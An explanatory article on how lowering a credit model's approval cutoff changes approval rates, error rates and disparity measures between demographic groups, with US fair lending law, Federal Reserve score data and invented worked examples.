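# Changing a credit model's approval cutoff to reduce group disparities

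## How a credit score becomes a decision, and what discrimination law asks of it

A lender that uses credit scoring decides most applications by estimating with a statistical model how likely the applicant is to repay, then comparing that estimate with a cutoff, the lowest score it will approve. In the simplest case, the same cutoff applies to everyone. Scores are usually distributed differently across groups defined by race, sex or age, so a single cutoff tends to approve a larger share of one group than another and to make mistakes at different rates for each. Raising or lowering the cutoff changes these differences, even though no decision takes race, sex or age into account. In the United States, fair lending law forbids discrimination in credit and has sometimes required a lender to give up a neutral practice when another would meet its needs equally well and harm a protected group less.

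### From score to decision

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises banks. Its manual for examiners includes *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter whose text dates from March 2007, which describes how a lender builds a scoring model for credit cards. The modeller takes a sample, normally at least 1,000 past accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applicants. In a portfolio of ordinary borrowers, "badly" typically means 90 days or more behind on payments, or written off. The modeller then looks for characteristics that separate good accounts from bad, such as past payment behaviour, current debt and time in the present job, and assigns points for each. The applicant's total is the score. Race cannot be one of the characteristics, and examiners expect a bank's management to have left it out.

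A score of this kind ranks people by risk. FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, run from 300 to 850 in their classic form and rank people by the risk that they will fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months. A person at 700 is a better risk than a person at 650, but to estimate how much better, the lender has to check how past borrowers at each score fared and convert the scores into probabilities. Many newer models produce the probability directly. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) describes a model that takes an applicant's data x and returns an estimated probability of repayment f(x), between 0 and 1. The lender approves the applicant if f(x) ≥ α, where α is the cutoff. With α at 0.80, an applicant at 0.83 gets the loan and an applicant at 0.79 does not, though the lender expects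 79% of people like the second applicant to repay.

The lender chooses α. According to the FDIC chapter, management estimates how much revenue a higher approval rate would add and how much the extra bad accounts would cost, often considers marketing and customer service too, and chooses a balance that suits its risk tolerance. Two banks with identical scores can therefore choose different cutoffs. Some banks send applicants within a band of scores to a human reviewer. Others use two scores, each with its own cutoff, and review more closely the applicants who pass one and fail the other. A bank may also set separate cutoffs for separate populations, such as the customers of different products, which is different from setting separate cutoffs for men and women.

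Lenders also change their cutoffs over time. When a model starts to predict less well, the FDIC says, changing the cutoff is one of the most common remedies and often the easiest, since the bank can bring its loss rate back to target without building a new model. A bank that wants to grow may lower its cutoff and accept more losses. Lenders are therefore used to moving cutoffs, though doing so to narrow a gap between groups is less familiar.

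The model ranks applicants, and the cutoff determines how far down the ranking the lender approves loans. Suppose five people score 0.95, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.60. With a cutoff of 0.80, the lender approves the first three, and with a cutoff of 0.70, it also approves the fourth. With any single cutoff, the lender can't approve the fifth person and refuse the fourth.

A new model can do that because it may rank the same people differently. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) describe two models that are each right about 80 per cent of people, but only one selects men and women at sharply different rates. They argue that lenders can nearly always find such substitutes if they look. Gillis and colleagues also search for better models. Changing the cutoff is cruder, since it keeps the same ranking and affects only applicants who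 score between the old cutoff and the new one.

### Measuring the gap between groups

One invented example can illustrate all the usual measures. A lender with a cutoff of 0.80 receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, a protected group (one the law protects from discrimination) and a comparison group. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.4.

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Decision |
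|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.9 | 800 | 720 | 80 | Approve |
| Comparison | 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 120 | Deny |
| Protected | 0.9 | 600 | 540 | 60 | Approve |
| Protected | 0.4 | 400 | 160 | 240 | Deny |

The approval rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the lender approves. Here it is 80 per cent for the comparison group and 60 per cent for the protected group. The adverse impact ratio is the protected group's rate divided by the comparison group's, which is 60/80, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

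The other two rates depend on what borrowers would do with the money. The true positive rate is the share of applicants who would repay that the lender approves. It is 720 out of 800, or 90 per cent, in the comparison group, and 540 out of 700, or 77 per cent, in the protected group. The false positive rate is the share of applicants who would default that the lender approves: 80 out of 200, or 40 per cent, against 60 out of 300, or 20 per cent. (Gillis and colleagues work with the false negative rate, the share of would-be repayers whom the lender turns away, which is 100 per cent minus the true positive rate.)

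Calibration means that applicants with the same score are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. The invented model has this property, because nine in ten applicants at 0.9 repay in both groups, and four in ten at 0.4. The FDIC uses the word in a weaker sense, to mean that scores match default rates across the lender's whole population. A model can be calibrated in the FDIC's sense without being calibrated within each group. For example, if 93 per cent of the comparison group's 800 high scorers repaid but only 86 per cent of the protected group's 600 did, the overall rate would still be 90 per cent.

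These measures can give conflicting results. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated, yet people who would repay are less likely to be approved if they belong to the protected group. More of that group's good borrowers have the low score (160 of 700, against 80 of 800), which they share with borrowers who would default. The false positive rate, however, is higher in the comparison group, where the lender approves a larger share of those who would default. Calling a lender's scoring "fair" or "unfair" therefore means little unless the speaker names the measure.

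A lender can calculate its approval rates by counting, but its true and false positive rates are partly estimates. They depend on whether the people it refused would have repaid, and it never lent to them. Modellers therefore make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved, a procedure called reject inference.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Two federal statutes matter most. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress widened in 1976, forbids creditors to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised rights under consumer credit law. The Fair Housing Act of 1968, as summarised by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026), forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin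 in the sale, rental or financing of homes. Both Acts apply to mortgage lenders, but normally only the first applies to credit card issuers.

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) gives a clear example from the hearings that preceded the 1974 Act, where witnesses described lenders who required single women to find a male co-signer for a mortgage. Disparate impact is the disproportionate harm that a neutral rule does to a protected group, and it is unlawful under some statutes if the rule lacks a sufficient justification. A cutoff of 0.80 for everyone is neutral on its face, so if it approves 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another, a legal claim against it would be for disparate impact.

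In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a case about where Texas placed tax credits for low-income housing, the Supreme Court majority distinguished two kinds of discrimination claim. A plaintiff who alleges disparate treatment must prove discriminatory intent, while one who alleges disparate impact challenges a practice for its effects and its lack of a legitimate reason. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but it has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does. Lower courts accepted such claims under the credit act for decades. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed disparate impact from the credit regulation. Two organisations challenged the rule in court that October, according to *Trump Administration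 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the legal centre that represents them.

Where the law allows a disparate impact claim, the claim proceeds in three steps, with the burden of proof shifting between the parties. The framework grew out of employment cases. Black and colleagues trace the doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971 and the third step to a passing remark in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* in 1975. The version the Supreme Court set out in 2015 comes from a HUD housing regulation, which HUD had proposed to withdraw but had not yet withdrawn as of August 2026 (HUD, 2026).

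1. *Disparity.* The plaintiff must prove that a particular practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. A statistical gap is not enough if the plaintiff cannot point to a policy that produces it. In lending, raw approval rates are usually not enough either: Kumar and colleagues note that higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare applicants who were qualified for credit. The true positive rate comes closer to that idea than the approval rate does, though a court judges qualification on what the lender could see at the time and not on who later repaid.

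2. *Business necessity.* The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. For a cutoff the natural answer is that lending further down the ranking loses money.

3. *Less discriminatory alternative.* If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with a smaller discriminatory effect.

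The third and last step of a disparate-impact case concerns whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, and who bears the burden of proof there can decide the case. In the Texas litigation, the trial court required the housing department to prove that no such alternative existed, and ruled against the department when it could not. The court of appeals reversed because HUD's regulation placed that burden on the plaintiff. Black and colleagues object that this rule suits algorithmic lending badly, since the plaintiff lacks the data and the lender tries out many models anyway. They propose that lenders carry out a reasonable search for alternatives before deploying a model. Very little case law defines such a search. Gillis and colleagues point out that courts in lending cases have seldom reached the third step, and that regulators' enforcement actions typically end in settlements before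 anyone has to define what the search requires.

At the second step, the lender has to justify the cutoff as part of its practice. At the third, a plaintiff might propose a different cutoff as the alternative, arguing that approving at 0.75 would have met the lender's needs just as well.

### What makes a cutoff change indirect

A lender that wants to narrow a gap between groups can test several cutoffs on past applications, calculate each group's approval and error rates at each one, and consider those rates when choosing. It then decides each application based only on whether the applicant's score meets the chosen cutoff, so two people with the same score get the same decision regardless of group. Group membership can affect decisions only indirectly, through the group-level rates the lender considered when it chose the cutoff. The lender is not blind to group membership, since it may have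 moved the cutoff because of those rates.

The totals are hard to get outside mortgage lending. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires many mortgage lenders to record applicants' race and sex. For most other credit, according to Kumar and colleagues (2022), the regulation forbids lenders to ask for this information, except for voluntary self-testing, which few lenders do. In some enforcement cases, the CFPB has estimated race from surnames and addresses. A lender that does the same chooses its cutoff using estimates of who belongs to which group.

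With group-specific cutoffs, a lender might require a score of 0.80 from the comparison group and 0.70 from the protected group. If one applicant from each group scores 0.75, the lender approves the applicant from the protected group and refuses the other solely because of their group membership.

Whether a lender should prefer the indirect route depends on three questions. How much does moving the cutoff change approval and error rates, and do they change in the right direction? How much does the change cost the lender, and how much does it harm borrowers who would otherwise have been denied? Is the change lawful, and could a plaintiff cite the new cutoff as a less discriminatory alternative against a lender that kept the old one?

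## What moving the cutoff does to approval rates

Lowering a cutoff shared by all groups increases approvals in every group. Whether it also brings the groups' approval rates closer together depends on the share of each group's applicants who score between the old and new cutoffs, and on how the gap is measured.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from group A, the comparison group, and 1,000 from group B, the protected group. Its model sorts them into five score bands, with repayment probabilities of 95, 90, 80, 65 and 40 per cent. These probabilities are the same for both groups, so the scores are calibrated.

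| Repayment probability | Group A applicants | Group B applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 200 |
| 90% | 250 | 200 |
| 80% | 150 | 200 |
| 65% | 120 | 200 |
| 40% | 80 | 200 |

The lender approves everyone in the band at its cutoff and in the bands above. Four possible cutoffs give these results:

| Cutoff | A's approval rate | B's approval rate | B's approval rate ÷ A's | Gap in points | B's denial rate ÷ A's |
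|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 20% | 0.50 | 20 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 65% | 40% | 0.62 | 25 | 1.71 |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 20 | 2.00 |
| 65% | 92% | 80% | 0.87 | 12 | 2.50 |

Suppose the lender lowers its cutoff from 80 per cent to 65 and approves another 120 people from group A and 200 from group B. The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.87, above the four-fifths mark, and the gap between the approval rates falls from 20 percentage points to 12. But applicants in group B were twice as likely as those in group A to be denied before the change, and are two and a half times as likely after it. This is because denials fall by half in group B, from 400 to 200, and by 60 per cent in group A, from 200 to 80.

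If a stricter lender lowered its cutoff from 95 per cent to 90, the adverse impact ratio would improve from 0.50 to 0.62, but the gap in approval rates would grow from 20 percentage points to 25.

### When each measure improves

Let a and b be the approval rates of groups A and B before the cutoff falls. The marginal applicants are the people whose decision changes, here from denial to approval. If they make up a share x of all A's applicants and a share y of all B's, the new approval rates are a + x and b + y.

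The adverse impact ratio rises if (b + y)/(a + x) is greater than b/a. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

y/b > x/a.

Lowering the cutoff raises the ratio of B's approval rate to A's only if B's approvals grow by a larger proportion than A's. Moving the cutoff from 80 per cent to 65 adds 20 approvals to B's 60, an increase of a third, and 12 to A's 80, an increase of 15 per cent, so the ratio rises.

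The gap narrows if (a + x) − (b + y) is less than a − b, which simplifies to

y > x.

Lowering the cutoff narrows the percentage-point gap in approval rates only if the newly approved applicants are a larger share of B's applicants than of A's. Moving the cutoff from 80 to 65 meets this condition because it approves another 20 per cent of B's applicants and 12 per cent of A's. Moving it from 95 to 90 does not, because it approves another 20 per cent of B's applicants and 25 per cent of A's.

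The ratio of denial rates falls if

y/(1 − b) > x/(1 − a),

so the marginal applicants must be a larger share of B's denials than of A's. In the move from 80 to 65 they are 50 per cent of B's denials and 60 per cent of A's, and the ratio of denial rates gets worse.

When B starts with the lower approval rate, these conditions are progressively harder to meet. Any move that improves the ratio of denial rates also narrows the gap in approval rates, and any move that narrows the gap also raises the adverse impact ratio (the ratio of approval rates), but the reverse is not always true. A lender that lowers its cutoff can therefore show improvement most easily by reporting the adverse impact ratio.

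Even that improvement isn't guaranteed. If only 20 of B's applicants had scored 65 per cent and the other 180 had scored 40, moving the cutoff from 80 to 65 would have cut the adverse impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.67. A lender therefore needs to count the applicants from each group in the band it is about to approve. Raising the cutoff reverses these effects. A bank that raises its cutoff from 65 per cent back to 80 to reduce its losses lowers its ratio from 0.87 to 0.75.

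### Why the gap widens before it narrows

Real scores take many more than five values. A common simplification treats each group's scores as a normal distribution, or bell curve. Scanlan (2014), in *Brief of James P. Scanlan as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*, uses two such curves of the same shape, with averages half a standard deviation apart. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Scanlan, a lawyer who writes about the statistics of discrimination, was not a party to the Texas housing case but submitted the brief to the Supreme Court. The table moves the cutoff on his curves from strict to lenient.

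| A's approval rate | B's approval rate | B's approval rate ÷ A's | Gap in points | B's denial rate ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0% | 0.45 | 11.0 | 1.14 |
| 40% | 22.6% | 0.56 | 17.4 | 1.29 |
| 60% | 40.3% | 0.67 | 19.7 | 1.49 |
| 70% | 51.0% | 0.73 | 19.0 | 1.63 |
| 80% | 63.4% | 0.79 | 16.6 | 1.83 |
| 95% | 87.4% | 0.92 | 7.6 | 2.52 |

Both ratios rise steadily as the cutoff falls, while the gap in approval rates grows and then shrinks. The gap is widest when the cutoff is halfway between the two groups' average scores, where their score curves cross. The lender then approves about 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. Above that score, A's curve is higher, so each small reduction in the cutoff adds a larger share of A's applicants than of B's. The gap shrinks below it because B's curve is higher there.

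The effect of lowering the cutoff therefore depends on the share of applicants a lender already approves. A bank that offers a premium card to a small minority of applicants may widen the gap in approval rates between groups by lowering its cutoff a little, whereas a lender that already approves most applicants will usually narrow it.

### How real scores are distributed

The most detailed public figures by group come from the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Board staff matched a national sample of credit records from June 2003 with Social Security records of race, sex and age. They ranked the 232,467 people who had all three of the credit scores under study and converted each score to a scale from 0 to 100, on which 50 is the median. On one of these, the TransRisk score, the average was 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people,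 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. Averages differed even more by age, at 34.3 for people under 30 and 68.1 for those 62 and over. Men and women scored nearly the same.

The report also gives the share of each group in every tenth of the ranking, so anyone can work out how a given cutoff would have affected approval rates. The TransRisk figures for Black and white people are as follows.

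| The cutoff admits the top | White people admitted | Black people admitted | Ratio | Gap in points | Ratio of denial rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 2% | 0.14 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 35% | 7% | 0.19 | 28 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 55% | 15% | 0.27 | 40 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 65% | 22% | 0.33 | 43 | 2.2 |
| 70% | 75% | 32% | 0.42 | 43 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 84% | 47% | 0.57 | 36 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 92% | 70% | 0.76 | 22 | 3.8 |

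The pattern is the same as with the two bell curves, on a larger scale. As the cutoff rises, the gap in approval rates grows through the bottom three tenths, each of which held a larger percentage of all Black people than of all white people. The second-lowest tenth, for example, held 22.5 per cent of Black people and 8.5 per cent of white people. The gap levels off at the fourth tenth, which held 10.1 per cent of Black people and 9.9 per cent of white people. Even a lender that refused only the bottom tenth would have had an adverse impact ratio of 0.76.

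The pattern is the same for age. A cutoff at the median would have admitted 27 per cent of people under 30 and 74 per cent of people aged 62 and over, a ratio of 0.37. A cutoff that admitted the top 80 per cent would have raised the ratio to 0.74 and reduced the gap from 46 percentage points to 25.

Moving the cutoff can change which group has the higher approval rate. Asian people were less likely than white people to be at the very top or the very bottom of the TransRisk ranking. A lender that approved the top 30 per cent would have approved 31 per cent of Asian people and 35 per cent of white people. A lender that approved the top half would have approved 58 per cent of Asian people and 55 per cent of white people.

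The measured effect of a cutoff also depends on how race is identified. When the Federal Reserve used the racial make-up of each person's neighbourhood instead of Social Security records, the Black-white difference in average scores was 15.1 points instead of 28.4. A cutoff that refused the bottom tenth would have had a ratio of 0.88 instead of 0.76, so the source of the race data determines whether this cutoff passes the four-fifths rule. This matters for credit card and car lenders, who mostly have to estimate race.

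The figures are more than twenty years old, but newer ones are no narrower. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit bureau files with census and tax records for over 25 million people. In 2020 the average VantageScore, which runs from 300 to 850, was 746 for Asian people, 719 for white people, 670 for Hispanic people, 641 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, and 621 for Black people. The medians were further apart, at 743 for white people and 604 for Black people. Lenders typically call a score above 660 "prime", so a cutoff there would admit well over half of white people and fewer than half of Black people. The Black-white difference in averages was 95 points at age 25 and still 92 at age 60. (Bakker and colleagues also found that Black borrowers fell behind on payments more often than white borrowers with the same score, which affects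 error rates but not approval rates.)

These figures describe everyone with a credit score, but a lender sees only the people who apply. Mortgage applicants have better credit than average, and the studies of them that Bakker and colleagues cite found Black-white score differences of 10 to 60 points. An individual lender's approval rates could therefore differ much less between groups than the national distributions suggest, and its gap could start to narrow at a different cutoff.

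### Scanlan's objection

Scanlan argues that measuring disparities with these two ratios is unsound because they move in opposite directions. The rarer an outcome is, he says, the larger the relative difference between groups in experiencing it tends to be, and the smaller the relative difference in avoiding it. When a lender lowers its cutoff, denials become rarer, so relative differences in denial tend to grow while relative differences in approval shrink.

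Scanlan thinks this put lenders in an impossible position. Since at least 1994, federal agencies had encouraged them to relax lending standards, believing that racial differences in denial rates would shrink. The agencies generally monitored lenders by comparing those rates, so a bank that followed the advice would look worse to its regulators. *What the government gets wrong about fair lending*, his article in American Banker, illustrates the point with incomes. An income requirement of $85,000 admitted 34.6 per cent of white people and 17.3 per cent of Black people, and lowering it to $50,000 admitted 61.0 and 39.2 per cent. The change reduced the ratio of white to Black rates of meeting the requirement from 2 to 1.56, but raised the ratio of Black to white rates of failing to meet it from 1.26 to 1.56. The percentage-point gap also widened, from 17.3 to 21.8, though Scanlan doesn't mention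 it.

To argue that the usual measures are unsound, Scanlan imagines four lenders whose applicants have the same score distributions, one bell curve for each group. The lenders differ only in strictness, approving 20, 40, 70 and 80 per cent of group A. The strictest discriminates most by the ratio of approval rates, the most lenient by the ratio of denial rates, and the one that approves 70 per cent by the percentage-point gap. Scanlan holds that there is no rational basis for ranking them, since the groups differ by the same amount in every case. He also argues that where a score alone settles the outcome, the size of the disparate impact doesn't depend on the cutoff. If he is right, a lower cutoff could never be less discriminatory than a higher one, and the idea of moving it to reduce disparities would rest on a mistake.

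Official statisticians accepted Scanlan's arithmetic but not his conclusion. The National Center for Health Statistics, which had the same problem with death rates and medical care, recommended in 2005 that researchers measure every health disparity by the adverse outcome, for consistency. In *Race and Mortality Revisited*, Scanlan (2014) persuasively objects that this only replaces one misleading measure with another. Always using the adverse outcome makes figures comparable in form, but it cannot show whether two groups' circumstances have become more alike.

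Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) give a better reply in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*. They tested the pattern on rich and poor households in 43 low- and middle-income countries, and child deaths, immunisation and maternity care mostly behaved as Scanlan predicted. Relative differences tended to be larger where an outcome was rarer, and percentage-point gaps were small where it was very rare or very common and large in between. But these tendencies were "not necessities", since Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan had both fairly low child mortality and small relative differences. Houweling and colleagues concluded that ratios and gaps are both useful if one takes the overall level into account, ideally by comparing populations where that level is similar.

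For lending, this means that two lenders or two scoring models are best compared at the same overall approval rate. The reply is less helpful for a change of cutoff, because that changes the overall approval rate itself. The countries also differed in how unequal they were to begin with, whereas a lender that moves its cutoff keeps the same applicants in the same order. Scanlan's pattern is then almost automatic. In the Federal Reserve's figures, the ratio of Black to white denial rates rises at every step as approval widens from the top tenth to the top nine tenths.

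Scanlan's argument doesn't establish that the cutoff has no effect on disparate impact. He focuses on what he calls the strength of the forces that make the groups' outcomes differ, which moving a cutoff doesn't change, but a disparate impact claim concerns the harm a practice does to the people subject to it. When the invented lender lowers its cutoff from 80 per cent to 65, 200 more people in group B get loans, and the gap between the groups' approval rates falls from 20 percentage points to 12. If the lender refused only 2 applicants from group A and 10 from group B, the ratio of denial rates would be 5, the highest yet, even though almost everyone would be approved. Scanlan himself describes his exploration of whether a relaxed standard reduces disparate impact as somewhat uncertain.

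Scanlan's claim that the law doesn't specify a measure is better supported. HUD's housing rule does not state how to measure a disparate impact or how to tell which of two practices has the smaller one. Federal banking agencies' 2009 examination procedures refer to "substantial disparities in approval/denial rates", which covers both ratios. Scanlan says fair lending analyses have usually focused on denials, hiring cases on success rates, and Federal Reserve studies of lending on percentage-point gaps. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) describes traditional fair lending more broadly as a search for equal outcomes in loan approvals or interest rates.

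Comparing denial rates instead of approval rates can reverse the conclusion about the same lenders. National Mortgage Professional's *Racial Gaps In Mortgage Denials Persist Despite Industry Progress* gives 2020 denial rates of 27.1 per cent for Black borrowers and 13.6 per cent for white borrowers, so Black borrowers were denied about twice as often. Counting every application not denied as an approval gives approval rates of 72.9 and 86.4 per cent and an adverse impact ratio of 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

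### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

The four-fifths rule comes from hiring. A California advisory panel on employment testing used the figure in the early 1970s, and four federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures as a practical guide to which employers deserved a closer look. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one can be discounted if it is based on small numbers. Lenders borrowed the rule, although neither the Equal Credit Opportunity Act nor the Fair Housing Act mentions it.

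The four-fifths rule's main weakness for credit is that it favours lenient lenders. With Scanlan's two bell curves, a lender passes only if it approves more than about 81 per cent of group A, even though the scores and the difference between the groups are the same at every cutoff. The result also does not depend on whether the applicants could repay. The 0.8 threshold is arbitrary, since a lender with a ratio of 0.79 treats the groups almost exactly as one with a ratio of 0.81 does.

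A significance test calculates how likely a gap at least as large as the observed one would be if approval were unrelated to group membership. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), an employment case, the Supreme Court treated a difference of more than two or three standard deviations as hard to attribute to chance. With the cutoff at 80 per cent and 1,000 applicants in each group, the invented lender's gap is 9.8 standard errors. With the same approval rates of 80 and 60 per cent but only 20 applicants in each group, it would be 1.4, below the Court's threshold.

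Large lenders have so many applicants that nearly any gap in approval rates is statistically significant, so the significance test can't help them choose between cutoffs. Suppose a bank has 100,000 applicants in each group and approves 80 per cent of one and 79.5 per cent of the other. The adverse impact ratio is 0.99, but the difference is 2.8 standard errors. Moving the invented lender's cutoff from 80 per cent to 65 per cent only reduces its difference from 9.8 standard errors to 7.7.

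### A measure that ignores the cutoff

Lenders can also compare the scores themselves using the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the measure independent of the scale the scores use. In the five-band example, the average score is 83.5 in group A and 74 in group B, and the standard deviation within the groups is about 18, so the standardised mean difference is 0.53. Moving the cutoff doesn't change this figure because the calculation doesn't use the cutoff.

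Scanlan recommends something similar for cases where only the approval rates are known. His method assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve and uses the two rates to estimate the distance between the groups' average scores. Approval rates of 30 and 10 per cent imply a distance of 0.76 standard deviations, while rates of 15 and 5 per cent, which have the same ratio, imply 0.61. For the invented lender, the method gives 0.64, 0.59 and 0.56 at cutoffs of 90, 80 and 65 per cent. These estimates vary slightly because the five bands don't form a bell curve. Scanlan concedes that real distributions are rarely known to be normal, and that the method fails when part of a group has already been removed, for example because a lender screened out weak candidates before they applied.

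The difference between average white and Black scores is large on real credit scores. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found a standard deviation of 108 points in a national sample of Experian records from 2004 to 2015. The 98-point difference in 2020 is about 0.9 of that standard deviation, though the two figures come from different years and possibly from different scores. Scanlan's method gives a difference of 0.9 to 1.2 standard deviations for the Federal Reserve's TransRisk figures, depending on the cutoff. Across the same range of cutoffs, the adverse impact ratio ranges from 0.14 to 0.76.

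The standardised mean difference doesn't depend on the cutoff, so a lender can't improve it just by approving more people. That makes it a good way to compare two scoring models, but no use for comparing two cutoffs on one model. A bank that tracks only this number would see no change after lowering its cutoff, however many more of group B's applicants it approved.

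## What moving the cutoff does to error rates

When a lender lowers its cutoff, it refuses fewer people who would have repaid and approves more people who will default. Both changes happen in every group but by different amounts, so the gap between two groups' true positive rates can shrink while the gap between their false positive rates grows.

### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for one group of applicants. It plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis at every possible cutoff. If the lender refuses everyone, both rates are zero, at the bottom left corner. If it approves everyone, both are 100 per cent, at the top right. A useful score bows the curve towards the top left, because lowering the cutoff lets in most of the good borrowers before many defaulters. A score no better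 than chance gives a straight diagonal line.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve as one number, the probability that a randomly chosen applicant who would repay has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who would default, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a model that scores every applicant who would repay above every applicant who would default gives 1.

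A lender picks a point on the curve by choosing a cutoff. The curve's shape depends on how the score ranks people, which the cutoff doesn't change. Each group has its own curve, and a single cutoff sets one point on each. Lowering the cutoff moves both points up and to the right along their curves. Only a different score, from a better model or better data, could change the curves themselves.

### Error rates at each cutoff

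The invented lender with five score bands has 1,000 applicants in each group. If its scores are right, 835 people in group A would repay and 740 in group B. Its error rates are as follows, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Cutoff | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Gap in points | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Gap in points | Default rate among approved, A | Default rate among approved, B |
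|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45.5% | 25.7% | 19.8 | 12.1% | 3.8% | 8.3 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 22.5 | 27.3% | 11.5% | 15.7 | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 86.8% | 71.6% | 15.2 | 45.5% | 26.9% | 18.5 | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| 65% | 96.2% | 89.2% | 7.0 | 70.9% | 53.8% | 17.1 | 12.7% | 17.5% |

Lowering the cutoff from 90 per cent to 80 narrows the gap in true positive rates by about 7 points and widens the gap in false positive rates by about 3. Lowering it again to 65 approves another 78 good borrowers and 42 defaulters from group A, and 130 good borrowers and 70 defaulters from group B. This more than halves the gap in true positive rates and hardly changes the gap in false positive rates, but the default rates of the two groups' approved borrowers move further apart. If the lender starts from a very strict cutoff, lowering it first widens the gaps in both approval rates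 and true positive rates.

Scanlan's reversal also reappears. Lowering the cutoff from 80 to 65 per cent means far fewer good borrowers in group B are refused, but their likelihood of refusal rises from 2.2 to 2.8 times that of good borrowers in group A.

It isn't obvious which group the gap in false positive rates hurts. Group A's would-be defaulters get loans more often than group B's. *The Arity of Disparity* (Caro and Nelson, 2024) treats equal false positive rates as giving people an equal chance of avoiding loans they can't repay. On that view, the lender protects group B better.

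The two groups' error rates differ even though the score ranks both groups equally well. The AUC is 0.78 for each, and the curves nearly coincide. The difference comes from where a single cutoff lands on them. Suppose a share π of a group would repay, and a share p of the people in one score band would. Approving that band adds p/π to the true positive rate for every (1 − p)/(1 − π) it adds to the false positive rate, so the curve's slope there is

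slope = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − π) / π].

In the 80 per cent band the first factor is 4 for both groups. The second is 165/835 for group A and 260/740 for group B, so the slopes are 0.79 and 1.41. A ROC curve from a calibrated score gets flatter as it rises, so the steeper slope is at a point further down and to the left, where the true and false positive rates are both lower. The same cutoff therefore falls earlier on the curve of the group with the lower repayment rate.

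### Why default rates differ among approved borrowers

Moving the cutoff does not change anyone's score, so a calibrated score stays calibrated. In the 65 per cent band, 35 per cent of applicants in each group would default, whether or not the lender approves them. The default rate among all approved borrowers still differs between the groups, because it is an average over the bands and the groups are distributed differently across them. With the cutoff at 65 per cent, 43 per cent of group A's approved borrowers are in the top band and 13 per cent are in the lowest approved band. In group B, 25 per cent are in each of those bands.

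A group's average repayment rate includes borrowers far above the cutoff, so it can differ from the rate among borrowers at the cutoff. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. It undermines the outcome test, a popular way of detecting discrimination proposed by the economist Gary Becker. Under this test, if a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank must be holding them to a higher standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) points out that repayment rates can differ without any discrimination if the groups' risks are distributed differently. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives an example in which two groups have different risk distributions but face the same 50 per cent cutoff. Approved borrowers repay 71 per cent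 of the time in one group and 64 per cent in the other, so the outcome test would wrongly indicate a double standard.

For the invented lender, the test would wrongly suggest that the lender holds group B to a looser standard, because that group's approved borrowers default more often. This apparent favouritism would grow as the lender lowered its cutoff, from 0.6 points at 90 per cent to 2.3 at 80 and 4.8 at 65, even though the lender always treated people with the same score alike.

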